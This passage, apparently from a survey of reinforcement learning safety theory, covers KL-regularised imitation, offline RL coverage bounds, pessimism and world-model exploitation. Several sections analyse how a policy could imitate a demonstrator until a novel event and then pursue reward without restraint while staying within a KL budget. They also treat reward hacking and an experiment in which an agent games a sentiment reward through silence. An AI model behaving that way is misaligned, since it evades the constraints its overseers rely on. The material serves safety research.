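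They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human pilot. The more information Mentee expects to gain from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. If Mentee's effective horizon is bounded, its performance in the limit is at least as good as the mentor's, and the probability that it defers tends to zero. However, it is not guaranteed to find something better that the mentor would never try.

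### A Bayesian imitator after a new event

If a trusted demonstrator never does anything disastrous, one might expect a good copy of the demonstrator to be safe as well. Developers of language models rely on something similar. They train a model to imitate human text, then use reinforcement learning to raise its reward while limiting how far the new policy π may move from the imitator β, which they call the base policy. The usual measure of distance is relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

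KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/β(a))

If π always takes an action to which β gives a probability of one in a thousand, the divergence is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats (10 bits). If β gives the action zero probability, the divergence is infinite, so any finite limit on the divergence excludes that action.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, ask what happens to this protection when β is a Bayesian imitation of the demonstrator rather than the demonstrator itself. They first warn that a small KL divergence from the imitator doesn't guarantee a small one from the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator never takes some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a million. The demonstrator's divergence from the imitator is tiny, and a new policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it. But the new policy's divergence from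 the demonstrator is infinite, because it gives that action a nonzero probability. Training an imitator makes only the first of these three divergences small.

Their main theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before. Suppose that a siren sounds for the first time, and let s be any program that predicts the demonstrator's actions. From s, build a second program s′:

- until the siren sounds, do whatever s does;
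- afterwards, search for actions that bring close to the maximum reward, and take them.

The second program, s′, is longer than s by at most Δ bits. These bits describe the event, the reward function, a number that sets when the search stops, and a fixed amount of code for the search itself. Under a Solomonoff prior, s′ therefore has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of s. The two programs make identical predictions up to the siren, so no record of the demonstrator, however long, changes that ratio, just as a million presses of A don't change the ratio between Same and Dud.

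Every program s has such a partner s′, so the partners together hold at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the posterior weight. After the siren, the imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The ratio inside the logarithm is at most 2^Δ, and the divergence is at most

log₂ 2^Δ = Δ bits, or ln 2^Δ = Δ ln 2 ≈ 0.69Δ nats

(The published theorem has Δ/log 2. With base-2 logarithms that is the same bound. With natural logarithms it comes to 1.44Δ, which is still true but about twice as large as necessary, because converting bits to nats means multiplying by ln 2 rather than dividing.)

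For Δ = 20, a limit of 14 nats would thus permit a policy that imitates the demonstrator until the siren and then pursues reward without restraint. The limit covers the agent's whole lifetime, and imitation before the siren uses up none of it, so the agent can wait.

More training data helps only because simple events get used up, so the next new event takes longer to describe. This effect is extremely weak. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One reason is that reaching a given step for the first time is a new event, and there are always enormous step numbers with short descriptions, such as 10 to the power of 100.

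The theorem is sound, but its practical importance depends on the size of Δ. Cohen and colleagues consider the fixed part small, describing it as the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. In an ordinary programming language, that code would take at least hundreds of bits, while a limit of 20 nats is only about 29 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a reward-seeking policy would fit within limits like that. It does show that, for a given event, no amount of data can raise the required divergence above a fixed number of bits, even if the demonstrator would never behave that way.

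### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The base version of Mixtral wrote the student's lines in a conversation, and a reinforcement learning agent wrote the teacher's. A separate model rated how positive the student's replies were, and this rating, between 0 and 1, was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the base policy. Instead of the usual penalty per token (a word or part of a word), the agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

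The agents learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tended to get a silent student, and an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty replies. After that, the base model predicted silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the conversation. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for this switch, and the agent fell silent less reliably.

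Cohen and colleagues then had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. The figures show how often it chose the first of the two.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

A budget of 10 nats allows the agent to behave reliably in a way that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from the human data than from the model of those data, as the theory predicts. But they were guessing about the training data and did not measure this. A low average divergence per token is also little reassurance. When they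 trained agents on conversations twice as long with the same total budgets, the divergence per token halved, but empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test one step of the theorem, in which the new behaviour is simple because "maximise the reward" has a short description. Silence is simple for other reasons. They also consider both Mixtral and their training too weak to show the full failure. Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian predictor either. Language models often continue any pattern that has begun to repeat, which alone could explain why silence came to add so little KL divergence. Whatever the mechanism, the result does show that a large and unwelcome change in behaviour can fit within a small KL budget.

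### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues take their remedy from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. The agent ranks its hypotheses about the demonstrator by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining hypotheses gives it.

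Suppose one hypothesis gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The imitator uses the lowest probability for each, so it does A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks the demonstrator what to do. If one hypothesis predicts A after the siren and another predicts B, both with certainty, the lowest values are zero and the imitator always asks.

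If the true description of the demonstrator is among the remaining hypotheses, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. A policy kept within a given KL divergence of this imitator is therefore within the same divergence of the demonstrator, and it never does anything the demonstrator would never do. For the true description to remain in the set for all time with probability 1 − δ, α must be smaller than δ times that description's prior weight.

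Under that condition, a demonstrator with a 20-bit description and δ = 1% requires α to be below about one in a hundred million, so even very improbable hypotheses can make the agent ask for help. The requests become rarer, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all time is finite. But that sum would still be finite if the probability at step t were 1/√t, which would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and no end to them afterwards. The method also needs someone to answer the requests, so an agent that has only a fixed dataset can't use it.

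Nobody can run the ideal version, because it requires the full posterior over programs. Cohen and colleagues suggest using a group of separately trained models instead, but where a catastrophe is possible, they hesitate to endorse this without a strong argument that the group covers all the plausible hypotheses. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far a system surpasses it.

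*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies caution to the reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training, instead of to the imitator. With an ordinary reward model, policies trained with a KL penalty, which limits their distance from a reference policy, did much better than policies trained without one. With the pessimistic reward model, policies trained without the penalty did better, which the paper attributes to the penalty excluding good policies. This is encouraging evidence that low scores for doubtful answers can replace a limit on distance, though the comparison doesn't test behaviour after an unprecedented event.

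## What is proved about learning a policy from a fixed dataset

A learner with a fixed dataset cannot explore or ask for help, so the theory of offline reinforcement learning studies how good a policy the learner can guarantee from N records and what those records must contain. Roughly, a cautious learner can do about as well as any policy the dataset covers well, if the learner's assumptions about cases the dataset does not cover are right.

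### The concentrability coefficient

The usual measure of coverage is a policy's concentrability coefficient C, the largest value of d(s,a)/μ(s,a) over all state-action pairs. Here d(s,a) is the fraction of the policy's visits that go to the pair (s,a), with later visits discounted, and μ(s,a) is the fraction of the dataset that consists of that pair.

Suppose 90% of the presses in a button log are of A and 10% are of B.

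| Policy | Ratio for A | Ratio for B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press A | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.56 | 5 | 5 |
| Always press B | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If the log has no presses of B, the ratio for B has zero in the denominator, so C is infinite for every policy that ever presses B, even once in a million presses.

For the policy "always press B", a log of N records contains N/C B-presses on average. The error of an average over n records shrinks like 1/√n, so the error for this policy shrinks like √(C/N).

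In longer tasks, C can become enormous. Suppose a good policy presses B ten times in a row, the state includes all presses so far, and the people who made the log chose each press by tossing a coin. Only one run in 1,024 contains the full sequence, so C is 1,024. For twenty presses, C is about a million.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the coefficient of a single policy from the uniform coefficient, the largest over all policies. Most older theory assumed that the uniform coefficient was bounded, but real datasets rarely meet that condition. For example, driving data usually come from human drivers and so cover only what human drivers do (*A Tutorial*, 2025).

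### Errors that double at every step

Most tasks have too many states to list in a table, so the learner picks its Q-function from a class of candidates, such as all linear functions of d chosen features. Realizability is the assumption that this class contains the correct function. In ordinary prediction, if realizability holds and the data are well spread, the number of examples needed to learn a linear function grows only polynomially with d.

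Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that when a task has many steps, it is not enough for the Q-function of every policy to be linear in the features and for the features in the data to be spread as evenly as possible over all d directions. Any algorithm still needs on the order of (d/2)^H records to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with 90% probability, where H is the number of steps.

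The example is easiest to follow with d = 8. Each step has four ordinary states, which are in the data, and one special state, which isn't. The special state's feature vector is the sum of the four ordinary ones divided by 2. If each ordinary state has value v, linearity makes the special state's value 4v/2 = 2v, so any error in the estimate of v doubles. One action leads from every ordinary state to the special state of the next step. The doubled error therefore enters the estimates for the ordinary states one step earlier, and doubles again in the estimate for that step's special state. Over 20 steps the error grows about a millionfold.

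Compare two versions of this task. In the first, the ordinary states at the last step give a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the second, +1 is slightly more likely, so the average reward is about one millionth. The data distributions are otherwise identical, but the policy's value from the first special state is 0 in the first version and 1 in the second. Telling the two versions apart takes on the order of 4^20 samples of the last-step reward, or about a trillion.

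The special states are untested, like button B, but here the learner's inductive bias about them is correct. The linear rule would give the right answer if the learner knew v exactly. The learner fails despite this correct bias because the rule magnifies the small estimation errors that any finite dataset leaves.

Wang and colleagues also describe cases where a polynomial number of records is enough. One is when the learner can run policies itself and record their total rewards, which an offline learner can't do. Another is when the data distribution is close to that of the policy under evaluation. So the learner can always evaluate the policy that produced the data, as expected from the theorem on on-policy value convergence.

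### Two candidates that both pass

Concentrability is infinite in that example because the special states never appear in the data. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that even a finite uniform coefficient and realizability would not be enough together. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved this conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021).

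The problem has only two actions and two candidate Q-functions, one of which is correct for every policy, and the uniform coefficient is at most 16. Even so, any algorithm that reliably finds a good policy needs at least on the order of S^(1/3) records, where S is the number of states. Since S can be arbitrarily large, no fixed number of records is enough.

In their construction the learner makes a single choice. Leaving out discounting, action 1 is worth 3/8. Action 2 leads to one of a large number of intermediate states, chosen at random from a hidden subset called the planted states. A planted state leads either to X, which pays 1, or to Y, which pays 0. An unplanted state leads to Z or Y, but no policy can reach an unplanted state. The task is one of these two worlds:

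| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of action 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Action 1 is better in World 1 and action 2 is better in World 2. The dataset samples all intermediate states evenly, both planted and unplanted. In both worlds, 1/8 of these records lead to X, 3/8 to Z and 1/2 to Y. The reward at Z would show which action is better, but the dataset doesn't include it. The dataset can still satisfy concentrability because no policy can reach Z.

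Even with realizability, the learner has too few records to test the two candidates at individual states. A correct Q-function gives each intermediate state a value equal to the average value of the states that follow it, and checking this for one state requires several records from that state. With a trillion intermediate states and a thousand records, almost certainly no state appears twice, so the learner can average only across different states.

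Candidate 1 gives every intermediate state a value of 1/4, which matches the average value of what follows, 1/8 × 1 + 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/4. Candidate 2 gives every intermediate state a value of 1/2, which also matches the average, 1/8 × 1 + 3/8 × 1 = 1/2. Both candidates therefore pass, whichever world the data came from.

The difficulty comes partly from too much variety in the data, which Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. If the dataset contained only the intermediate states that a policy can reach, the learner could count how often they lead to X. An online learner would solve the problem by trying action 2 a few hundred times.

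A dataset full of unreachable states is rather artificial, so Foster and colleagues prove a second theorem for data that come from actual policies. The required number of records is then at least on the order of the smallest of roughly S^(1/3), 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)). This bound is weak for well-covered data, because 2^(C/32) is only 4 at C = 64, the lowest value the theorem allows, though it is about a million at C = 640.

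A stronger assumption about the candidates, called completeness, avoids the barrier. It requires the class to contain, for every candidate, the function that gives each state-action pair its average Bellman target under that candidate. The learner can then fit this function to the data and compare the result with the candidate. Adding functions to the class makes realizability easier to satisfy, but even one addition can destroy completeness. Xie and Jiang found in 2021 that realizability alone is enough under a stronger coverage condition, in which no next state is much more likely after any action than it is in the dataset.

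### Subtracting the width

Those results are limits on every algorithm. The main positive result is about pessimistic algorithms, which choose actions by a low estimate of their value instead of the most likely estimate.

Take a machine with several buttons. For each button i, the log gives an average reward m(i) and a width b(i) such that the true average r(i) almost certainly lies between m(i) − b(i) and m(i) + b(i). The pessimistic rule picks the button p with the highest value of m − b. For any other button i,

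r(p) ≥ m(p) − b(p) ≥ m(i) − b(i) ≥ r(i) − 2b(i)

The first step holds because r(p) is inside its interval, the second because p's interval has the highest lower end, and the third because r(i) is inside its interval. So the learner loses at most 2b(i) compared with always pressing i. This bound doesn't depend on the widths of the other buttons' intervals, however poorly the log covers those buttons.

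Suppose the log has 1,000 presses of A, of which 800 paid a coin, and 2 presses of B, both of which paid. Rashidinejad and colleagues use the width √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)) for a button with n presses, where k is the number of buttons and δ limits the chance that some interval misses. With k = 2 and δ = 5%:

| Button | Presses | Average | Width | Average minus width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
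| B | 2 | 1.00 | 1.05 | −0.05 |

A greedy learner, which compares only the averages, picks B, while a pessimistic one picks A. If B really pays half the time, it will win both of its two presses one time in four, and the greedy learner will then lose 0.3 coins per press for as long as it runs. If B really pays every time, the pessimist loses 0.2 coins per press. B would need 36 wins in 36 presses before the pessimist preferred it to A. The guarantee is consistent with both cases because it limits the loss relative to A to about 0.09 but gives no useful limit on the loss relative to B.

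With many buttons, greedy choice can fail even when most of the data come from the best button, because one of the rarely pressed buttons is likely to have paid out unusually well by chance. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, for any log size of at least 500 records, there is a machine on which the greedy learner's expected loss is nearly 0.3, although more than 90% of the presses are expected to be of the best button. The pessimistic learner's loss is of order √(C/N), up to a logarithmic factor, where C is the best button's coefficient and N is the number of records. The same holds when loss is measured against any other button, with that button's coefficient as C.

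In one-step problems with a single state, pessimism isn't always the best method. When most of the log consists of the best action, copying the most frequent action fails with a probability that falls exponentially in N. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that no single setting of the penalty lets the pessimistic rule match this while also keeping its guarantee for less expert data. In one-step problems with two or more states, pessimism is optimal for the whole range of data, from expert to less expert, up to logarithmic factors.

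### Pessimism over many steps

In a multi-step task, an overestimate also spreads to earlier states through the Bellman target. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, handle this by subtracting a penalty Γ(s,a) at every step. Their method works backwards from the last step, estimating the average Bellman target for every state-action pair, subtracting the penalty, and using the lowered values to compute the targets for the step before. In the tabular setting, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) uses a penalty proportional to 1/√n for a pair with n records, and gives pairs with no records the same penalty as pairs with one.

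For the proof, let e(s,a) be the correct average target, given the values already computed for the next step, minus the method's estimate. A negative e means that the estimate is too high. If the learned policy always takes the action with the highest estimate, its loss against a comparison policy is at most

(sum of e along the comparison policy's path) − (sum of e along the learned policy's path)

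where both sums are expected values in the real environment. Without a penalty, the second sum is the dangerous one. The learned policy chose its actions because their estimates were high, so it tends to visit pairs with a negative e, and subtracting a negative sum adds to the loss. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation.

Now suppose Γ is at least as large as the error of the estimate before the penalty. After the penalty, every e lies between 0 and 2Γ. The second sum can't be negative, so it no longer adds to the loss, and what remains is

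loss ≤ 2 × (expected sum of Γ along the comparison policy's path)

As with the buttons, only coverage of the comparison policy matters. Jin and colleagues prove that for linear decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, no method can improve on this guarantee in the worst case by more than factors of the feature dimension and the horizon.

They emphasise that the theorem does not assume sufficient coverage, but its bound still depends on coverage. If the comparison policy visits state-action pairs with no data, Γ is as large as the total reward could be, and the bound gives no useful guarantee. They do assume that the dataset came from the same decision process in which the policy will act, with rewards and next states that depend only on the recorded state and action. This excludes confounding like that in the example of the doctors.

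The number of records these bounds require can also be discouragingly large. For a table with S states, Rashidinejad and colleagues bound the loss by a quantity of order √(SC/((1−γ)^5 N)). With 100 states, C = 2 and an effective horizon of 100, the total reward is at most 100. Ignoring constants and logarithms, bringing the bound down to 1 then takes about two trillion records, while their lower bound for any method corresponds to about a hundred million. These theorems are more useful for judging which data matter than for deciding how many records to collect.

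### The case for optimism

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dispute that such proofs single out pessimism. They study machines with several buttons and at least one recorded press of each, and compare rules that choose the highest value of

average reward + α/√n

A negative α gives a pessimistic rule, zero gives the greedy rule, and a positive α gives an optimistic rule, which favours buttons with few presses. For fixed numbers of presses and α within a suitable range, all these rules are provably minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that no rule has a much smaller worst-case loss.

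In the log with 1,000 presses of A and 2 of B, a pessimist loses most if B is excellent, and an optimist loses most if B is poor. The same uncertainty about B limits both losses.

Xiao and colleagues' result is consistent with that of Rashidinejad and colleagues because the two papers take the worst case over different sets of problems. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems in which the best action makes up at least a fraction 1/C of the data, while Xiao and colleagues also include problems in which the data contain few examples of the best action.

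Xiao and colleagues prove that, even when rules are compared problem by problem, none comes within a constant factor of the best achievable loss on every problem. Pessimism does well if the log has plenty of data on at least one good action, and optimism does well if it has plenty on all the bad ones. The first condition is easier to meet. With ten actions, of which a random five have plenty of data, their bound for the pessimistic rule is better at least 99.6% of the time. With two actions, each rule is better half the time. In their simulations, the share of problems on which pessimism did best approached 100% as the number of actions grew.

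They then propose a criterion under which pessimism wins. It divides a rule's loss by the error in estimating the best action's value from the log when the best action is already known. Pessimism keeps this ratio below a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the number of records, while the ratio for the greedy and optimistic rules can exceed any such limit.

In the example, we can use 1/√n as the error. If A is best and B yields a reward half the time, an optimist loses 0.3, about ten times the error for A of about 0.03. If B is best and always yields a reward, the pessimist loses 0.2, less than a third of the error for B of about 0.7.

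The criterion therefore does not penalize a learner for missing a good action that rarely appears in the log. No theorem requires this choice about which mistakes to penalize. It seems sensible when competent people produced the data, since they will have used good actions often. It is much less sensible when the log consists mainly of bad actions, because a pessimistic learner will then choose another bad action.

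### Where the width comes from

The proofs for pessimism require an uncertainty width at least as large as the estimation error. With only a few actions, the learner can calculate this width from the number of times each action appears in the dataset. In a large state space, nearly every count is zero or one, so the learner has to use data from other states, and its function class determines how much it can infer from them.

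For linear functions, the usual width is

β √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

where φ is the feature vector of the state-action pair, Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the records plus the identity matrix, and β sets the level of confidence. Consider a log with 1,000 presses of A and none of B. If each button has a feature of its own, the width for B is β, the same as with no data at all. If the two buttons share one feature, so that the class contains only functions that treat them alike, the width for B is β/√1001, or about 0.03β.

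The second learner is confident about B only because its function class makes B equivalent to A. If B is a dud, its true value lies outside the interval and the guarantee fails. Pessimism protects a learner from uncertainty that its function class can express. Protection from other uncertainty depends on inductive bias, as with the programs Same and Dud. A Bayesian learner depends on its prior in the same way, although Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that its loss also shrinks like 1/√N under standard regularity conditions.

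Recent theory weakens the assumptions about coverage and the function class together. *A Tutorial* first assumes a linear decision process and data that cover all policies. It then requires coverage of only a single policy, and finally replaces the linear process assumption with completeness. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) studies learners that approximate only the optimal Q-function from data with partial coverage, a setting closer to how engineers use Q-learning.

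*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang, 2025) points out that realizability is often insufficient for evaluation and testing as well as for learning. In ordinary prediction, one can choose between two candidates by scoring them on data held back from training. But in the two-worlds example, a second log of the same size and kind would almost certainly not help choose between the two Q-functions.

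## What is proved about planning in an imperfect model

When a learner compares policies inside a world model, a policy's value in the model may differ from its value in reality. The theorems bound this difference in terms of the model's single-step error, the effective horizon, and how far the policy departs from the data.

### From one-step errors to value errors

The usual measure of one-step error is the total variation distance between the predicted and the true probabilities of the next state, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If a model gives an action a 1% chance of breaking a machine and in fact the action never breaks it, the distance is 0.01. Let δ be the largest such distance over all state-action pairs, let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and write h for the effective horizon 1/(1−γ). Kearns and Singh's simulation lemma, from 2002,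 then states that for every policy

|value in reality − value in the model| ≤ γδ/(1−γ)² = δh(h−1)

If the model also predicts rewards with an error of up to ε, the bound grows by hε.

The transition term grows with the square of the horizon h because both the number of possible mistakes and the potential loss from each one grow with h. At each of the roughly h steps that count, the model puts the agent in the wrong state with probability at most δ. Each mistake can spoil the rewards of all later steps, which are worth up to about h.

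Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the usual proof overcounts. It lets the model misplace a further δ of its probability at every step, which soon adds up to more than all the probability there is. They instead track the overlap between the model's probabilities and the true ones, which is still at least (1−δ)ᵗ after t steps, and get the bound

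h − h/(1 + (h−1)δ)

For δ = 0.01, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Effective horizon (also the highest possible value) | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

A simple example reaches the new bound exactly. A machine pays one coin per step forever, but in the model it has a 1% chance per step of breaking down permanently. At h = 100, the machine is worth 100 coins, but its value in the model is about 50.

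A learner that plans in the model can lose up to twice the bound, as Lobel and Parr also note, because the model may undervalue the best policy by the full bound and overvalue the chosen policy by the same amount. At h = 10 and δ = 0.01, the loss is at most about 1.7 out of 10. At h = 100, it is at most 99.5 out of 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

Since the bound is exact, only further assumptions or better models can give a better guarantee. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that the improvement has to come from the objective used to train the model. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) instead assumes that the world is deterministic and smooth. Let L be the largest factor by which one step under the policy can stretch the distance between two states. The bound then contains h/(1−γL) in place of h². If L is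 0.9, the factor 1/(1−γL) never exceeds 10, so the bound grows only in proportion to the horizon. If L is 1, the bound grows quadratically again, and if γL reaches 1, the theorem no longer applies.

### A separate term for the change of policy

The simulation lemma needs δ, the worst error anywhere, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe as hard to achieve or assess in practice. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, use two other quantities. One is the model error εₘ, the average total variation distance on the states that the data-collecting policy visits, taken at the time step where it is largest. A learner can estimate this from held-out data. The other is the policy shift ε_π, the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the new policy's action probabilities and the old policy's.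 If no reward exceeds r_max, then

real return ≥ model return − [2γ r_max(εₘ + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)² + 4r_max ε_π/(1−γ)]

The model's forecast may be too high by an amount that grows with the model's error on familiar data and with how differently the new policy acts. Both effects grow with the square of the effective horizon.

With γ = 0.9, r_max = 1 and εₘ = 0.01, the quantity in brackets is 1.8 + 400ε_π, while the return is at most 10. If a policy changes just 2% of its choices, the bound subtracts 9.8, which is nearly the whole range. If the log contains only button A and the policy always presses B, ε_π is 1 and the bound subtracts about 402. The theorem therefore remains true when data are missing, but only because it gives no useful guarantee about B.

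Janner and colleagues also analyse short rollouts, which start from real recorded states and run for k steps in the model. Taken literally, their first bound for this method is best at k = 0, when the model isn't used at all. Each extra step reduces the quantity in brackets by at most ε_π/(1−γ), because the new policy replaces the old one sooner, but adds at least twice that for possible model error.

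They found the first bound too pessimistic. In their measurements, the error of trained models on new policies rose with the policy shift, but more slowly when the models had more data. Their second bound therefore uses the error εₘ′ on the new policy's own states, and it favours using the model whenever εₘ′ is smaller than ε_π. For γ = 0.9 and ε_π = 0.1, the best rollout length is 22 steps if εₘ′ = 0.01, but the model gives no gain if εₘ′ = 0.1. Luo and colleagues cite the quadratic growth of error as the reason such methods keep rollouts below about ten steps, although some benchmark comparisons favour longer ones.

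Measuring εₘ′ requires running the new policy in the real environment. Janner and colleagues' method does this during training, but an offline learner has only a fixed dataset, so it has to guess εₘ′ from how its model usually generalises.

### Policies in the wrong order

A planner doesn't need correct values if it ranks the policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, by Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, therefore defines exploitation as a pair of policies whose ranking under the model is the reverse of their ranking in reality.

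Suppose a coin toss sends a player to one of two machines. Button A never wins a prize on either. Button B wins 60% of the time on machine 1 and 40% on machine 2, but its chance of winning is 50% for both in the model. A policy is a pair of probabilities, p and q, of pressing B on machines 1 and 2. The true chance of a prize is 0.3p + 0.2q, and the model's estimate is 0.25p + 0.25q.

| Policy | p | q | True chance | Model's estimate |
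|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.470 | 0.4625 |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.464 | 0.4675 |

The first policy is better, but the model ranks the second higher. The two formulas give different relative weights to p and q, so one can always lower p a little and raise q by slightly more, which improves the estimate and reduces the true chance.

The paper's main theorem generalises this to policy sets that contain an open subset, meaning that for at least one policy in the set, every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities gives another policy in the set. A model is exploitable on such a set unless the policies have the same ranking in the model as in reality, or they all have equal value in either the model or reality.

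The proof compares the gradients of the model's value function and the true one. The gradient at a policy is the direction of change that raises the value fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions anywhere in the open subset, some small change raises one value and lowers the other, as with p and q. Stepping forwards and backwards along that change then gives two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. Otherwise, the gradients agree in direction throughout the subset. With finitely many states and actions, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so its behaviour in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere. The gradients must then agree in direction for all policies, and from this Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that the two rankings are identical.

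Near-optimal policies can also end up in the wrong order. Value changes smoothly with the action probabilities, so the policies within any fixed distance of the best value, however small, also contain an open subset. In the example, moving both policies a hundred times closer to "always press B" gives p = 1 and q = 0.9985 for the first, and p = 0.999 and q = 0.9997 for the second. Both are within 0.0004 of the best possible chance, and the model still ranks them in the wrong order. Requiring nearly deterministic policies doesn't help either, because those policies also contain an open subset.

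The theorem doesn't cover finite sets of policies. If the player must always press the same button on a given machine, only four policies remain. The model puts no two of them in the wrong order, though it ties "B on machine 1 only" with "B on machine 2 only" when the first is better. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no general condition that guarantees a safe but imperfect model for a finite set, and they doubt that a simple one exists.

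The theorem proves that a badly ordered pair of policies exists, but not that a planner will choose the worse policy from such a pair. In the example, pressing B every time is the best policy both in the model and in reality, so a planner that optimises fully in this model loses nothing.

### The relation to reward hacking

Reward hacking is the corresponding problem with a faulty reward function. Skalse and colleagues defined it in 2022 in the same way, as two policies that the proxy reward and the true reward rank in opposite orders, and proved that it is unavoidable on sets of policies that contain an open subset. Their proof relies on a policy's value being linear in the rewards. Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed the argument about gradients because value is not linear in the transition probabilities, whose effects multiply over later steps. That argument applies to any two value functions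 of this kind and yields Skalse and colleagues' theorem as a special case.

For any case of model exploitation, one can construct a faulty reward function that reverses the ranking of the same two policies in the real environment. However, a faulty reward can also cause reversals that a faulty model of the dynamics cannot. For example, on a machine with no memory, a proxy that rewards action B instead of A reverses the ranking of "always A" and "always B". An error in predicting the next state cannot do this, because the next state does not affect the reward.

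Finite policy sets also make it easier to find a safe proxy reward. Apart from degenerate cases, there is always one that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without reversing any pair, for instance by tying some of them. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show by a counterexample that this guarantee does not carry over to models. Every possible model in the counterexample ranks the three policies correctly, which is harmless, but the guarantee fails because it requires a model that ranks them differently without reversing any pair.

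### The safe horizon

Tiny reversals hardly matter in practice, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a weaker condition. A model is ε-exploitable if it prefers one policy by more than ε while reality prefers the other by more than ε. Such a disagreement requires value errors that add up to more than 2ε over the two policies, so at least one of the errors must exceed ε. Lobel and Parr's bound rules this out if the horizon is short enough. Setting the bound equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon:

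H = ((1+ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ))/2

If the effective horizon is at most H, no set of policies contains a reversal larger than ε. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so a tolerance of 1 is about 9% of the highest possible value at that horizon.

| Worst one-step error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 |
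| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.0001 | 101 |

When δ = 1, the model may be completely wrong somewhere, and H is 1 + ε. For small δ, H grows roughly like √(ε/δ), so planning ten times as far ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

The formula is exact in the worst case. Suppose a machine pays one coin per step until it breaks. Button A is harmless and button B breaks the machine 1% of the time, but the model swaps the two buttons. Its one-step predictions are off by at most 0.01. At an effective horizon of 100, the model values "always press B" at 100 and "always press A" at 50, but the true values are 50 for B and 100 for A.

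Typical errors may do less harm than the formula allows. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared the formula with two exploitable models in a three-state example at γ = 0.9. The largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula allowed reversals of up to 8.79 and 8.52.

### The worst error and untried actions

For missing data, the important part of the safe-horizon theorem is its definition of δ as the worst error over all state-action pairs. The rest of this paragraph is an inference from that definition rather than a result in the paper. A low test error on logged data can't bound δ. If a model is perfect on a log that contains only presses of A but completely wrong about B, its test error is 0, its δ is 1, and its safe horizon is 1 + ε. Even if one record in a million is a press of B, being completely wrong about B adds at most a millionth to the average error.

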